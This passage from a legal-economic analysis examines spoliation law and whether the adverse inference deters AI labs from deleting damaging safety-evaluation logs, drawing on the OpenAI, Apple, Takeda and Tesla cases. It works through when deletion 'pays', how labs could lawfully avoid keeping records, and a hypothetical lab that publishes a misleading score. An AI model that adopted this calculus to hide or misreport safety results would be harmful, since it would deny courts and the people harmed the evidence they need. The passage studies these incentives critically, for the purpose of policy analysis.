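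The authors also argued that the deletion was itself spoliation because OpenAI faced "substantial legal uncertainty" about its conduct. Both judges thought this argument too weak to justify disclosing the legal advice. The plaintiff in the chatbot case would have to rely on a similar argument, because testing a model is not a crime. That plaintiff would need to show that the advice furthered the destruction of evidence, and a general worry about lawsuits would probably not be enough.

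Neither judge decided whether OpenAI had a duty to keep the datasets in 2022 or whether it meant to deprive anyone of evidence. The recovered copies could prevent a court from reaching the question of intent, because Rule 37(e) gives no remedy for lost information that a party has replaced. The authors say the copies are incomplete. In July 2026, other plaintiffs said in a brief that the authors planned a separate spoliation motion about the books data.

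A lab without a backup would find deleted evaluation logs harder to replace than pirated books, which other people may still have.

### Hidden advice and open facts

If a lab's lawyers take part in a decision to delete something, the lab can probably keep what they say secret, but not the facts. Stein said OpenAI's lawyers improperly stopped Trinh from answering a question about non-privileged facts. In the 20-run example, the plaintiff could ask who shortened the retention period and when, whether they had read the 4 transcripts, and what happened to the lab's other folders, but not what a lawyer had recommended.

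Suppose the employee wrote, "These failures would look terrible in court. Can we delete them?" The plaintiff could obtain this message in discovery if it went to another engineer, but would probably never see it if it went in confidence to the lab's lawyer as a request for advice. The crime-fraud exception might apply if the lawyer helped carry out the plan, but the plaintiff would have to give the judge some reason to suspect this without having read the message.

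Many lawyers would tell the employee to keep the logs, and if the employee deleted them anyway, attorney-client privilege would hide that advice too.

The lab might want to explain the deletion without revealing its legal advice. It could probably say that it deleted the logs because nobody was using them, since the judge held that OpenAI's similar statement about its datasets was not privileged. It could support this with access records showing that nobody had opened the folder for months, or with a list of other unused folders it deleted the same day. The plaintiff could test all of this without seeing the advice.

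Testimony about the employee's thinking is riskier. If the employee swore that they had never considered a future lawsuit, the plaintiff could argue that the lab had put the employee's state of mind in dispute and should disclose what its lawyers had told the employee. The lab could answer that the copyright ruling was about a belief that conduct is lawful, not an ordinary reason for clearing a folder. A judge could reasonably accept either argument. The lab's position would be much weaker if it said that its lawyers had approved the deletion, or that it had honestly believed it had no duty to keep the logs.

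The safest way to keep the legal advice privileged is to deny intent and say nothing more, because the plaintiff has to prove intent, just as the authors have to prove wilfulness. This worked fairly well in Actelion, where the in-house lawyer also relied on privilege, but the judge had an innocent explanation that fitted the other evidence. Skanska had no such explanation and lost. A lab that had lost only the records of its 4 failed runs would take a considerable risk if it gave no reason for the loss.

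The privilege can also make it difficult to prove an innocent motive. Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases, points out that a judge in a case against Anthropic had criticised that company for permanently storing books in a general library. A company might therefore delete pirated books because its lawyers consider it risky to keep them, rather than to hide anything from a court. Judge Wang nevertheless thought that OpenAI's deletion of its datasets could be evidence of wilful infringement, and a company could hardly prove an innocent reason without showing what its lawyers wrote. A lab whose lawyers told it to delete test conversations to comply with privacy law would also have to choose between proving its reason and keeping the advice confidential.

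### The ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and other publishers later joined the suit. They want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their work, and the logs of users' conversations are the obvious evidence. The duty to preserve is much easier to establish for these logs than in the books dispute, because the lawsuit was already under way. The Times also wrote to OpenAI in January 2024 asking it to keep the models' output.

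A year later, the publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to keep its logs. OpenAI replied that it lacked the technology to keep only the conversations that referred to the publishers' content. On 13 May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ..." from then on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly called the request inappropriate and said OpenAI would fight demands that compromised its users' privacy.

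On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions. In their brief, News Plaintiffs (2026) make the following allegations about the logs:

- OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer conversations on at least 24 occasions after the Times sued, which made them unsearchable.
- It destroyed nearly all the logs from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models.
- It destroyed billions of conversations that users had deleted or had chosen not to save.
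- It kept deleting logs after the order of May 2025, including about 5 percent of the 20 million that the two sides had selected as a sample. It filled the gaps with other conversations.

The publishers also accuse OpenAI of hiding its ability to search its logs. They say it told the court that it could not readily do this, when it already had the tools and a set of 78 million conversations with personal details removed.

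OpenAI's earlier filings and statements answer some of this. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that handing over even the 20 million conversations was out of proportion to the needs of the case and would expose private information. Judge Stein rejected that objection in January 2026. The same month, OpenAI insisted that it had not withheld anything the court had ordered it to produce, according to Hoodline's *Chicago Tribune Joins Big City Brawl Over OpenAI's Missing ChatGPT Logs* (2026). The publishers' own brief records OpenAI's reply that the 78 million conversations had been available for inspection since April 2025. OpenAI did not immediately comment on the July motion, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

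According to News Plaintiffs, Judge Wang said in January 2026 that OpenAI's 19 billion redactions had made the sample "unusable", and in February she spoke of "an ongoing issue about how and whether" it had complied with her order to preserve the logs. Neither criticism is a finding that OpenAI disobeyed the order or meant to deprive the publishers of evidence. In mid-July, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) reported that she had told both sides to propose a timetable for their remaining briefs, so the sanctions motion was then at an early stage.

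The scale of the alleged deletion may be weaker evidence of intent than it seems. Much of it followed users' own choices, and OpenAI would have lost conversations that helped its case along with ones that hurt it, as Actelion did when it lost whole mailboxes. The publishers' better argument is that the losses skewed the sample. They say the substitutions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched material from the web, which would be more likely to contain their articles. Even if they are right, the skew would show intent only if OpenAI knew about it or wanted it.

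The preservation order may let the publishers avoid having to prove intent. They rely first on Rule 37(b), which allows a court to punish a party for disobeying a discovery order, and they cite New York decisions that excluded evidence after merely negligent failures. They also ask for curative measures under Rule 37(e)(1) and invoke Rule 37(e)(2) as a further ground. Among other things, they ask the court to find that the logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying of their work. This amounts to an adverse inference, so a judge might well hesitate to grant it without proof of intent to deprive, which the Ninth Circuit required in the Montana case. But the publishers are suing in a different circuit and can point to an order that they say OpenAI disobeyed.

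A plaintiff suing over a chatbot could ask for a similar order at the start of the case. It would not bring back logs deleted before the model's release, but the lab would find it much harder to excuse any deletion after the order.

### Finding out that a test exists

Project Giraffe, an internal OpenAI project on the reproduction of copyrighted text, is the part of the publishers' case closest to safety testing. The News Plaintiffs say its staff collected tens of millions of ChatGPT conversations and ran what OpenAI called evaluations on them. They accuse OpenAI of concealing this work, but not of deleting its results.

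The publishers first saw the name in June 2024, as a search term in a document attached to an e-mail. In early 2025, OpenAI told them that the Giraffe tool they had identified did not do what they were asking for. In January 2026, OpenAI's chosen witness on the subject was so poorly prepared that Judge Wang ordered him to come back. By the publishers' account, he described the evaluations in April, six weeks after the deadline for gathering facts. The publishers then asked for the evaluations OpenAI had carried out since the lawsuit began, or at least a list of any it was withholding as privileged. Judge Wang refused, but left them free to ask again.

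OpenAI disputes how relevant this material is, and told the court that the Giraffe analysis was meant to answer a different question from the publishers'. Even so, some of the largest news organisations in the United States took almost two years to get from learning the project's name to obtaining detailed testimony about it. Those who think the inference already deters deletion assume that a plaintiff can use discovery to learn how many runs there were. A plaintiff may eventually manage this, but a bereaved family with one law firm would find it much harder and might settle first.

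In a February court filing in another case, OpenAI (2026) itself accused its opponents of spoliation over disappearing messages. It argued that they had a duty to preserve communications about the business of xAI, a rival lab, and about competition in generative AI. That is a broad description of what a company must keep, and a future plaintiff could cite it against OpenAI.

### An alleged instruction to destroy evidence

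Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026, alleging that they took trade secrets to help OpenAI develop consumer devices. OpenAI denies this. On 31 August Apple told the court that it had examined a laptop it once issued to Chang Liu, an engineer who had left for OpenAI in January. According to Claims Journal's *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (2026), Apple said the laptop contained evidence that Liu had "sent instructions for destroying evidence" to an OpenAI colleague and that the colleague had agreed to follow them.

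Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that Apple's expert concluded that in June Liu told the colleague, Alyssa Peng, to have Apple-issued devices "restored" and then to start using them more. The defendants replied that Apple does not argue that either of them deleted or restored anything. If they are right, no evidence is missing and Rule 37(e) does not apply. But if Apple later finds that evidence is missing, it may have a written instruction to rely on, as the competitor did in the Plantronics case.

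Apple would still have to address the message's timing, because it came before the lawsuit, and whose intent it shows. Tsai (2026) remarks in *Apple's New Evidence in OpenAI Lawsuit* that there seems to be a lot of evidence against Liu, but Apple is suing OpenAI. OpenAI could argue that Liu acted for himself, as Archer successfully argued about its employee in the aircraft case.

Apple's investigation depended partly on luck. Tsai quotes a report that Apple learned of Liu's alleged use of one of its circuit designs because his other computer had synced with the laptop. An engineer who deletes files from a lab's own servers is less likely to leave the plaintiff with a copy.

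On 13 October Judge Davila declined to decide between the two sides' experts on deletion or spoliation. But he called Apple's concern that logs and metadata could be lost "well-taken", and partly for that reason he ordered a faster exchange of evidence. The defendants had to produce the device copies they had already made, along with Liu and Peng's messages to each other since January. Apple could also question Liu and Peng under oath.

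The next day, the judge said he was "highly likely" to forbid the use of Apple's secrets, as Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reports. He was less receptive to Apple's request to inspect every device and repository that held them, which he called a "huge ask". OpenAI agreed to copy the devices of 14 employees, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. Late in October, AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reported a further order for details of how OpenAI's employees used devices and tools. These orders and comments are not a finding that anyone destroyed evidence.

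Apple obtained the faster exchange without proving that anyone had deleted anything, let alone why. A plaintiff in the chatbot case could likewise ask for copies of the lab's access records and staff messages as soon as the lawsuit begins, before they expire. This would not recover the 4 transcripts, but it might preserve the records of who changed the folder's settings and what that person had read beforehand.

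## Whether the inference costs a lab more than the lost record would have

Even if a plaintiff might learn who shortened the retention period and why, the lab may think the deletion worth the risk, depending on how much it gains if nobody finds out and how much it loses if somebody does. Some lawyers already make this comparison for their clients. Sanchirico quotes a treatise that would let a client destroy documents whose content is "worse than the inference that would be drawn from their destruction", as long as nobody has requested them or is about to.

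### When deletion stops paying

Consider a lab that cares only about money and is deciding whether to delete the logs of its 4 failed runs. Its decision depends on six quantities:

- a is the chance that the lab loses the lawsuit if it produces the logs.
- b is the chance that it loses if the logs are missing and the factfinder draws no inference.
- c is the chance that it loses if the factfinder draws the adverse inference.
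- L is the damages it pays if it loses.
- S is any further penalty for the deletion, such as a fine or the plaintiff's legal fees.
- q is the chance that the plaintiff discovers the deletion and the court finds intent to deprive.

If the lab keeps the logs, it expects to pay aL on average. If it deletes them, it expects to pay bL when it gets away with it and cL + S when it does not, which averages (1 − q)bL + q(cL + S). Deletion stops paying once this average reaches aL. Dividing by L and rearranging gives the condition:

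q ≥ (a − b) / (c − b + S/L)

The numerator is what the lab saves if nobody discovers the deletion. The denominator is how much more the lab pays if it is caught than if it isn't. Both are shares of the damages.

Suppose that a is 0.7, b is 0.3, c is 0.8 and the damages are $10 million. The lab expects to pay $7 million if it keeps the logs. If it deletes them, it expects to pay $8 million if the plaintiff discovers the deletion and proves the intent behind it, and $3 million otherwise. Without a further penalty, the threshold is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8, so the lab will delete the logs unless it thinks there is at least an 80 percent chance that the plaintiff will do both. The threshold is this high because successful deletion saves the lab $4 million, while failed deletion costs it only $1 million more than keeping the logs.

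A further penalty of half the damages, or $5 million, raises the cost of failure to $13 million and halves the threshold to 40 percent. q may still fall short of that, because the plaintiff must discover the loss, show that the lab had a duty to keep the logs, and prove the intent to deprive. If each step had a 70 percent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, q would be only 34 percent.

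If the inference only puts the plaintiff back where the logs would have, then c equals a. With no further penalty, the fraction's numerator and denominator are equal, so the threshold is 100 percent. The lab pays $7 million if the deletion is detected, the same as if it had kept the logs, and $3 million if it isn't, so it has nothing to lose by trying. Sanchirico thinks the usual instruction works roughly like this. Scheindlin and Orr's proposal would make the instruction easier to obtain, but an instruction that only restored the balance between the parties would still not deter a lab that thought it might escape detection.

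The lab has a stronger incentive to delete if the transcripts are worse than jurors would imagine. If a is 0.9 and c is 0.8, deletion pays even when the lab is certain to face the inference. A default judgment, which makes c equal to 1, would lower the threshold in the original example to 57 percent. If q were 10 percent, deterrence would require a penalty on top of the inference of 3.5 times the damages, or $35 million in a $10 million lawsuit.

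### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats a deletion without proven intent as though nobody had noticed it, but the judge may still let the jury hear about the loss. According to Allman's *Dealing with Prejudice* (2020), courts have used this option widely, perhaps more than the rule's drafters expected.

Suppose the plaintiff has a 50 percent chance of discovering the deletion and then a 30 percent chance of proving intent. Suppose also jurors who hear about the loss without an instruction find against the lab half the time. The lab would then expect to pay about $4.5 million if it deleted the logs. That is $700,000 more than if judges kept all unproven cases from the jury, but still far below the $7 million cost of keeping the logs.

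Most lawsuits settle, and the amount depends on what the two sides know at the time. A plaintiff who doesn't know about the 4 failed runs might accept about $3 million, while one who has discovered the deletion and has an even chance of proving intent could reasonably ask for about $5.5 million. The inference can therefore cost the lab money without any judge ruling on it, but only if the plaintiff learns of the missing logs before signing.

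The lab may also profit from the deletion outside court. Its published score of "16 of 16" might reassure customers or satisfy a regulator. If deleting the logs brings in a further $1 million this way, the threshold in the original example rises from 80 to 100 percent. Only gains that depend on the deletion count. The lab could publish the same false score and keep the logs, so the deletion would help mainly by making it harder for an auditor or a disgruntled employee to expose the score. The deletion can also hurt the lab, because its engineers lose examples they could use to fix the model, and customers may leave if the deletion becomes public.

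One test can also matter in many lawsuits. If 50 families sue over the same model for $10 million each, a single $5 million penalty adds only 1 percent to the $500 million at stake, and the threshold goes back up to 78 percent. But the families' lawyers can share what they learn, so one finding of intent could hurt the lab in all 50 cases.

The person who deletes the logs may not be the one who pays. An engineer who expects blame for a delayed release gains personally from hiding failed evaluations, while the company pays any damages. The adverse inference affects what that engineer does only if the company responds to the threat, for instance by restricting who can delete logs.

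This conflict can also protect evidence. A manager who wants the logs destroyed may need help from staff who would share none of the savings and might risk criminal penalties. According to the treatise Sanchirico quotes, a client's employees will not be willing to go to prison for the client. The treatise also describes how the financier Ivan Boesky ordered ledgers recording a secret agreement to be destroyed, without knowing that his secretary had copied them.

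### How often courts impose the inference

The most careful count of spoliation disputes is Lee (2011), *Motions for Sanctions Based Upon Spoliation of Evidence in Civil Cases*, a study for the committee that later rewrote Rule 37(e). Lee searched the docket records of civil suits filed in 19 federal districts in 2007 and 2008 for terms such as "spoliation" and "adverse inference", then read the records of every case the search found. He excluded suits by prisoners, suits by people without lawyers, and suits transferred into large consolidated groups. In 209 of the remaining 131,992 cases (0.15 percent), a party had raised spoliation in a motion.

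In 153 of those cases, a party asked for sanctions. Judges granted the request in 27 and refused it in 68. Most of the others ended without a ruling, often because the parties settled. Where the missing evidence was electronic, judges granted 20 requests and refused 38. They gave an adverse inference instruction in only 14 cases, electronic or otherwise, or roughly one for every 9,400 suits filed. Scheindlin and Orr cite a high rate of adverse inferences in electronic cases, 57 percent, but it is based on only 23 cases, 13 of which had one.

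These figures are not enough to calculate q, because nobody knows how many of the 131,992 cases involved deliberate destruction. If one case in 1,000 did, the 14 instructions would mean that about 11 percent of the culprits faced the inference; if one in 100 did, about 1 percent. Both estimates are probably too high, since some circuits at the time accepted negligence as grounds for the instruction, and a few of the 14 parties may have been merely careless.

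Lee warns that he could not firmly estimate how often spoliation becomes an issue. In a separate 2009 survey of lawyers in cases with electronic evidence, 7.7 percent of plaintiffs' lawyers and 5 percent of defendants' lawyers said that someone had claimed spoliation. Most accusations evidently never become motions. Lee also excluded consolidated suits, which matters here because courts handled the Actos and pelvic mesh claims in such groups and might do the same with a large number of suits over one chatbot.

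The timing in Lee's study favours a lab that settles early. Spoliation first appeared in the records an average of 513 days after filing, whereas the average civil case ended after 253 days. The comparison exaggerates the advantage, because cases with spoliation disputes were unusually bitter and long. They ended at trial 16.5 percent of the time, against 0.6 percent for civil cases generally. Lee also noticed that parties had filed several of the spoliation motions shortly before settling, which suggests they were using the motions to bargain.

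He does not call companies foolish for worrying. A small chance of a severe penalty can be worth avoiding, and the dispute is expensive. An earlier study found that each type of dispute over electronic evidence raised a party's legal costs by about 10 percent. A lab that would otherwise spend $2 million on its defence might therefore spend another $200,000, which is small compared with the $4 million it could save by deleting the logs.

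The available figures since the 2015 rule are less thorough. Logikcull's *Spoliation Sanctions Are Increasingly Difficult to Obtain*, from a company that sells discovery software, covers 237 rulings from 2016 through 2018. In 2018, judges fully granted 18 percent of requests for the severe measures that require intent and refused 73 percent outright. They fully granted 25 percent of requests for curative measures and refused 64 percent.

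Logikcull also reports that between 60 and 63 percent of requests succeeded at least partly each year from 2010 to 2014. The share then fell to 45 percent in 2015 and 36 percent in 2018. The company attributes the decline to the new rule, but the largest drop came in 2015 and the rule took effect only that December. Judges may have begun to follow the drafters' thinking early, or parties may have started to bring weaker requests.

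The starting figure of about 60 percent may also be too high. Lee found a success rate of 28 percent in docket records, while an earlier study of published orders found 57 percent. Judges may be more likely to publish an opinion when they impose a sanction, so published rulings can make sanctions look more common than they are.

Some people predicted that companies would keep less electronic information once the inference became harder to obtain. Allman, who supports the rule, says there is no evidence of this. A colleague who manages compliance at a large corporation told him that better technology had made preservation much more accurate. If Allman is right, the inference may never have had much influence on how much companies kept. But most of what companies keep is harmless, so the total could stay steady even if they changed how often they deliberately delete damaging records.

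Nobody seems to have measured how often labs delete records undetected. If a lab deletes logs and settles without anyone noticing, the deletion does not appear in a docket search or a count of rulings. Researchers could perhaps estimate how often this happens by comparing a random sample of labs' surviving logs with their bills for computing time, but the labs would have to cooperate, and those with something to hide would be the least likely to.

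### What jurors do without the record

It should be easier to measure a, b and c, because researchers can show the same lawsuit to three groups of mock jurors and change only the evidence. One group would read the 4 transcripts, another would hear nothing about them, and a third would learn that the lab had deleted them and receive the adverse-inference instruction. The share of each group that found against the lab would estimate one of the three chances. The researchers would need about 300 people in each group to tell a rate of 70 percent reliably from one of 80 percent.

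Experiments of this kind on spoliation instructions seem to be scarce. *Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence* (Thompson, Scurich and colleagues, 2017), which is loosely related, simulated the trial of a defendant accused of firing a gun. An expert had found no gunshot residue on the defendant, and the study varied how much this should have counted in the defendant's favour. In the first of its two experiments, 115 juries of undergraduates adjusted their verdicts in the right direction.

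This result gives some support to the idea that jurors can reason sensibly about missing evidence. They might give more weight to a gap in a numbered list of runs than to a vague suspicion that other tests existed. But the simulated trial was a criminal one in which nobody had destroyed evidence, so the experiment cannot show whether jurors would be angry with a lab that deleted unfavourable results, or how much a judge's instruction would add.

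Sanchirico doubts that the instruction adds much. A judge normally gives it only when other evidence already suggests that the lost record was unfavourable, and jurors can usually hear that evidence anyway. The formula's c might then be only slightly higher than the chance of losing once jurors know about the deletion.

Real trials can't replace an experiment, but they show that a party can win despite the inference. Plantronics won its trial in 2017 even though the judge gave the jury an adverse-inference instruction about an executive's deleted emails. An appeals court later ordered a new trial because the judge had excluded an expert's testimony about the deletions.

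An adverse-inference instruction can put a plaintiff's victory at risk. In a Missouri case, Philip Berger sued his employer, Copeland, over contaminated metalworking fluids. The judge told jurors that if a party had wilfully destroyed files, they could assume the contents would have been unfavourable to that party. The jurors awarded Berger $5 million in compensation and $23 million in punitive damages. According to Midpage's *Philip H. Berger v. Copeland Corporation, LLC* (2016), the judge then ordered a new trial, partly because the instruction was a mistake. The appeal court's opinion, *Philip H. Berger, Appellant, v. Copeland Corporation, LLC, Respondent*, cites a 1926 Missouri decision that treated such an instruction as an improper comment on the evidence.

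The Montana probation officer also escaped a verdict because the judge had penalised the loss of the footage too harshly. A plaintiff must therefore discount the inference by the chance that it will not survive an appeal. If one in five victories that relied on it were reversed, c in the example would fall from 0.8 to 0.64. The lab would then be better off facing the inference than producing the transcripts.

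### The verdicts against Takeda and Tesla

Two trials suggest that jurors can punish a company far more heavily than the example assumes. In the first Actos case in the consolidated litigation, a federal judge in Louisiana allowed the jury to draw an adverse inference from Takeda's missing files. In April 2014 the jury awarded a man with bladder cancer and his wife $1.475 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $6 billion against Takeda and $3 billion against Eli Lilly, which had helped to market the drug.

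In October 2014 the judge cut the punitive damages to about $27.7 million for Takeda and $9.2 million for Lilly, a combined 25 times the compensation. The following year Takeda agreed to pay up to $2.4 billion to settle thousands of similar claims.

Even after the cut, Takeda faced a punitive award 25 times its own share of the compensation. If the loss of the files had caused the whole award, S/L would be 25, and with the other numbers from the example, a chance of less than 2 percent would deter a lab. But the plaintiffs also argued that the companies had concealed the cancer risk, which could have led to punitive damages even if every file had survived. The jury punished Lilly severely too, although the lost files in dispute were Takeda's. Nobody can tell how much of the award was for the missing evidence, or whether the files would have made the jury even angrier.

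In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs accused Tesla of withholding crash data, a copy of which their expert eventually recovered from the car's computer. The crash happened in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot and bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killing Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend.

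In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, according to CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla's appeal in $243 million Autopilot fatality case*. Tesla owed about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked the judge to set the verdict aside. Its lawyers blamed the driver and objected to the accusation of a data cover-up, as TechYes reports. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

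Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in summer 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If that limit is based on Tesla's own share of the compensation, about $43 million, the punitive award would fall to roughly $129 million.

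The jurors in this case could see the recovered data, so they did not have to infer what it contained. We can therefore learn little about c from the verdict. We may learn more about S, since jurors who believed that Tesla had hidden the data could have punished it for that, but they also heard evidence about how Tesla had designed and promoted Autopilot. The recovery depended on the plaintiffs having the car's computer to examine, and a family suing over a chatbot would have no equivalent.

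Large verdicts may deter companies more than the final payments would justify. An executive who remembers the $9 billion award against Takeda and Lilly, but not the reduction six months later, may be very cautious about deleting anything. Deterrence depends on what the people in charge believe about q and S, which they may overestimate or underestimate.

### Sanchirico's case for moderate enforcement

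Sanchirico's 2004 defence of lenient rules uses an example similar to an AI lab deleting evaluation records. A manufacturer chooses how safe to make its product and later decides whether to destroy documents from its product tests. The effect of tougher enforcement on product safety depends on how much the manufacturer would gain by destroying the documents.

Some manufacturers gain very little by destroying documents. Slightly tougher enforcement makes them keep the documents but hardly changes what they expect to pay. In the original example, at the 80 percent threshold, the lab expects to pay $7 million whether it keeps or deletes its logs. Persuading it to keep them gives the court better evidence, but gives the lab almost no new reason to build a safer chatbot.

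The new reason comes from manufacturers that keep destroying evidence despite tougher enforcement. Suppose the lab could have built a safer model with no failed runs, and would then have expected to pay $2 million. If q is 20 percent, the lab with the unsafe model deletes its logs and expects to pay $4 million, so the safer model would have saved it $2 million. If q rises to 40 percent, the lab still deletes its logs but expects to pay $5 million, so the safer model would have saved it $3 million. Sanchirico compares this effect to a secret tax on unsafe products, because the court may never learn that the company is paying it.

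The tax stops growing once q reaches 80 percent, because the lab then keeps its logs and pays $7 million however much harder the court tries to catch deletions. Other labs would reach this point at different levels of q, so Sanchirico expects further enforcement to do less and less for safety. But it would do more and more for finding the truth at trial, because the next companies to stop destroying evidence as enforcement rises are the ones whose evidence mattered more to the outcome. A moderate level of enforcement would therefore make little sense if the aim is to find the truth.

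He adds that if the aim is better behaviour, a court need not catch many offenders as long as it punishes those it catches heavily. A 10 percent chance of a $10 million penalty costs a company as much on average as a 50 percent chance of a $2 million one, and is probably cheaper for the courts to administer. He thinks the law on perjury and obstruction of justice roughly follows this pattern.

Lee's figures are consistent with rare detection, but he found just one default judgment in nearly 132,000 civil cases. Courts have imposed heavy sanctions under the current rule, and Jones Day, a law firm that reviewed early decisions, describes several. One defendant deleted e-mails and files despite a court order to preserve them, and received a default judgment and an order to pay $325,000 in legal fees. Another group of defendants lost by default after giving a laptop to charity and deleting thousands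 of documents. But these defendants behaved flagrantly, and the firm observes that courts have set a high bar for proving intent. A lab that deletes four logs through a routine-looking setting would be much harder to punish.

If q is 5 percent and there is no further penalty, a lab that deletes its logs expects to pay $3.25 million. The threat of the inference then adds only $250,000 to the cost of an unsafe model. Sanchirico's argument might justify stopping at moderate enforcement, but it cannot show that current enforcement is moderate rather than negligible. He also wrote 11 years before the intent requirement lowered q in several circuits.

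Another part of his theory seems more relevant to labs. He argues that companies find it harder to escape liability by destroying evidence when many kinds of evidence can prove the same thing. If a plaintiff can win with any five of ten documents, a company that holds all ten must destroy six to be safe. A spreadsheet of scores, the graders' notes and the staff's messages could each help to prove the chatbot's failures. If they raised b from 0.3 to 0.6, deleting the transcripts would save the lab only $1 million, and the threshold would fall from 80 to 50 percent. This protection requires no proof of intent, but it depends on the records being in separate systems. If one retention setting covers them all, the lab can delete them together.

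## Lawful ways for a lab to have no damaging record

If one retention setting can remove all the evidence, a lab can avoid the adverse inference by applying that setting before it has any duty to preserve the records. In the $10 million example, a lab that unlawfully deletes its logs expects to pay $3 million if the plaintiff doesn't find out and $8 million if the plaintiff does. A lab that lawfully has no logs might expect to pay about $3 million in either case, so a lab that plans ahead has little reason to delete logs unlawfully.

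A lab could decline to run a safety evaluation, run it without keeping logs, delete all its logs on a short schedule, or have its lawyers direct the research and claim attorney-client privilege. The law limits each option, and most would deprive the lab of information it needs.

### Not running the test

The duty to preserve covers existing evidence and does not require a company to create any. A lab that never tests how its chatbot answers suicidal users therefore does not commit spoliation by having no results.

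Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that liability law can reward manufacturers for not researching whether their chemicals cause cancer or other diseases long after exposure. A person who sues over such a disease must produce scientific research showing that the product can cause it, and if the manufacturer doesn't do that research, probably nobody will. A company that does none can therefore generally avoid liability, while a company that finds a danger has created evidence for people who sue it. Some courts excuse a manufacturer whose research was as good as the science of the time allowed, but others don't, and a jury may decide that the research fell slightly short. Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for over 80 percent of chemicals in commerce, and she partly blames the liability rules.

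The economist Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, was more hopeful about strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. According to *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), he found that this rule leads companies to gather as much information as society would want.

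Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that a chatbot has a flaw that will cause $10 million of harm. A test costs $500,000 and always finds the flaw if it exists, and fixing it costs $1 million. A lab liable for all the harm expects to pay $2.5 million if it does nothing, $1 million if it applies the fix without testing, and $750,000 if it tests first, so it will run the test, as Shavell predicts.

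Now suppose that plaintiffs win only 20 percent of the time against a lab with no test results. Doing nothing then costs the lab $500,000 on average, so it is better off not knowing. This is essentially Wagner's criticism of Shavell. She thinks he wrongly assumed that plaintiffs could get their information elsewhere.

Insurance can further weaken the incentive to investigate, because a company that investigates may learn that it is a bad risk and face a higher premium. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that, when insurance is available, information can leave the company worse off even if it is free.

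Wagner limits her argument to diseases that appear late and have many possible causes. When someone dies after using a chatbot, a record of the conversation usually survives, so the family can show the chatbot's replies without the lab's research. The family may still struggle to prove that the conversation caused the death, but a lab gains less from ignorance than a chemical company does. Wagner's point that companies are penalised for knowing about a danger applies better to labs, because a failed test shows that the lab knew, which could increase punitive damages.

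Negligence law, by contrast, gives labs a reason to test, because courts also consider what a company should have known. According to Wagner, California courts have taken adequate testing to include long-term animal studies of a medical device, and follow-up studies of tampons after consumers complained of toxic shock syndrome. By the same reasoning, a lab that knows of several suicides linked to chatbots could be negligent if it doesn't test for that danger. Shavell found that negligence rules do not always lead to the right amount of research, and that the result depends on details such as whether a court can hold a company liable for failing to investigate. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), Wagner proposes liability rules that would make companies rigorously investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning.

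Customers may also push labs to test. A school system choosing a chatbot for teenagers could ask how it responds to a student in distress, and a lab with no answer might lose the contract.

Published safety frameworks put limited pressure on labs to run tests that might produce damaging records. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. California can fine a large lab up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a lab that never promised to test conversations with suicidal users does not violate its framework by skipping those tests.

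### Running the test without keeping logs

A lab could instead run the test, look at the results and store nothing. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, logs each run by default but has a setting that leaves out the individual samples. With that setting, the lab would keep a score of 16 out of 20 but no transcripts.

Spoliation law leaves the lab free to do this until a duty to preserve arises. After that, the lab may have to keep even data that would normally vanish within hours. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find pirated films, to start keeping visitor data that existed only briefly in its servers' memory. The court did not punish the site for not keeping the data earlier.

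A company that stops keeping records after it learns of a legal threat takes a greater legal risk. In *FTC v. Noland*, the defendants learned that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating their business and promptly moved their conversations to Signal, where they set messages to disappear. In 2021 a federal judge in Arizona found that they had intended to deprive the FTC of evidence and granted the adverse inference. A lab that stopped saving transcripts the day after a family's lawyer wrote to it would risk the same finding.

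The lab's staff would also remember some of what they saw. The plaintiff could ask an engineer under oath what the model had told the imaginary user, although the answer might be vague after 14 months.

Private testing is not always bad for the public. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a company that can test a product before a regulator decides whether to withdraw it. Both want unsafe products withdrawn and safe ones kept, but the company tolerates more risk. If the company tests in public, the regulator sees every result. If it tests in private, it can disclose all its findings or stay silent, but it cannot fake them.

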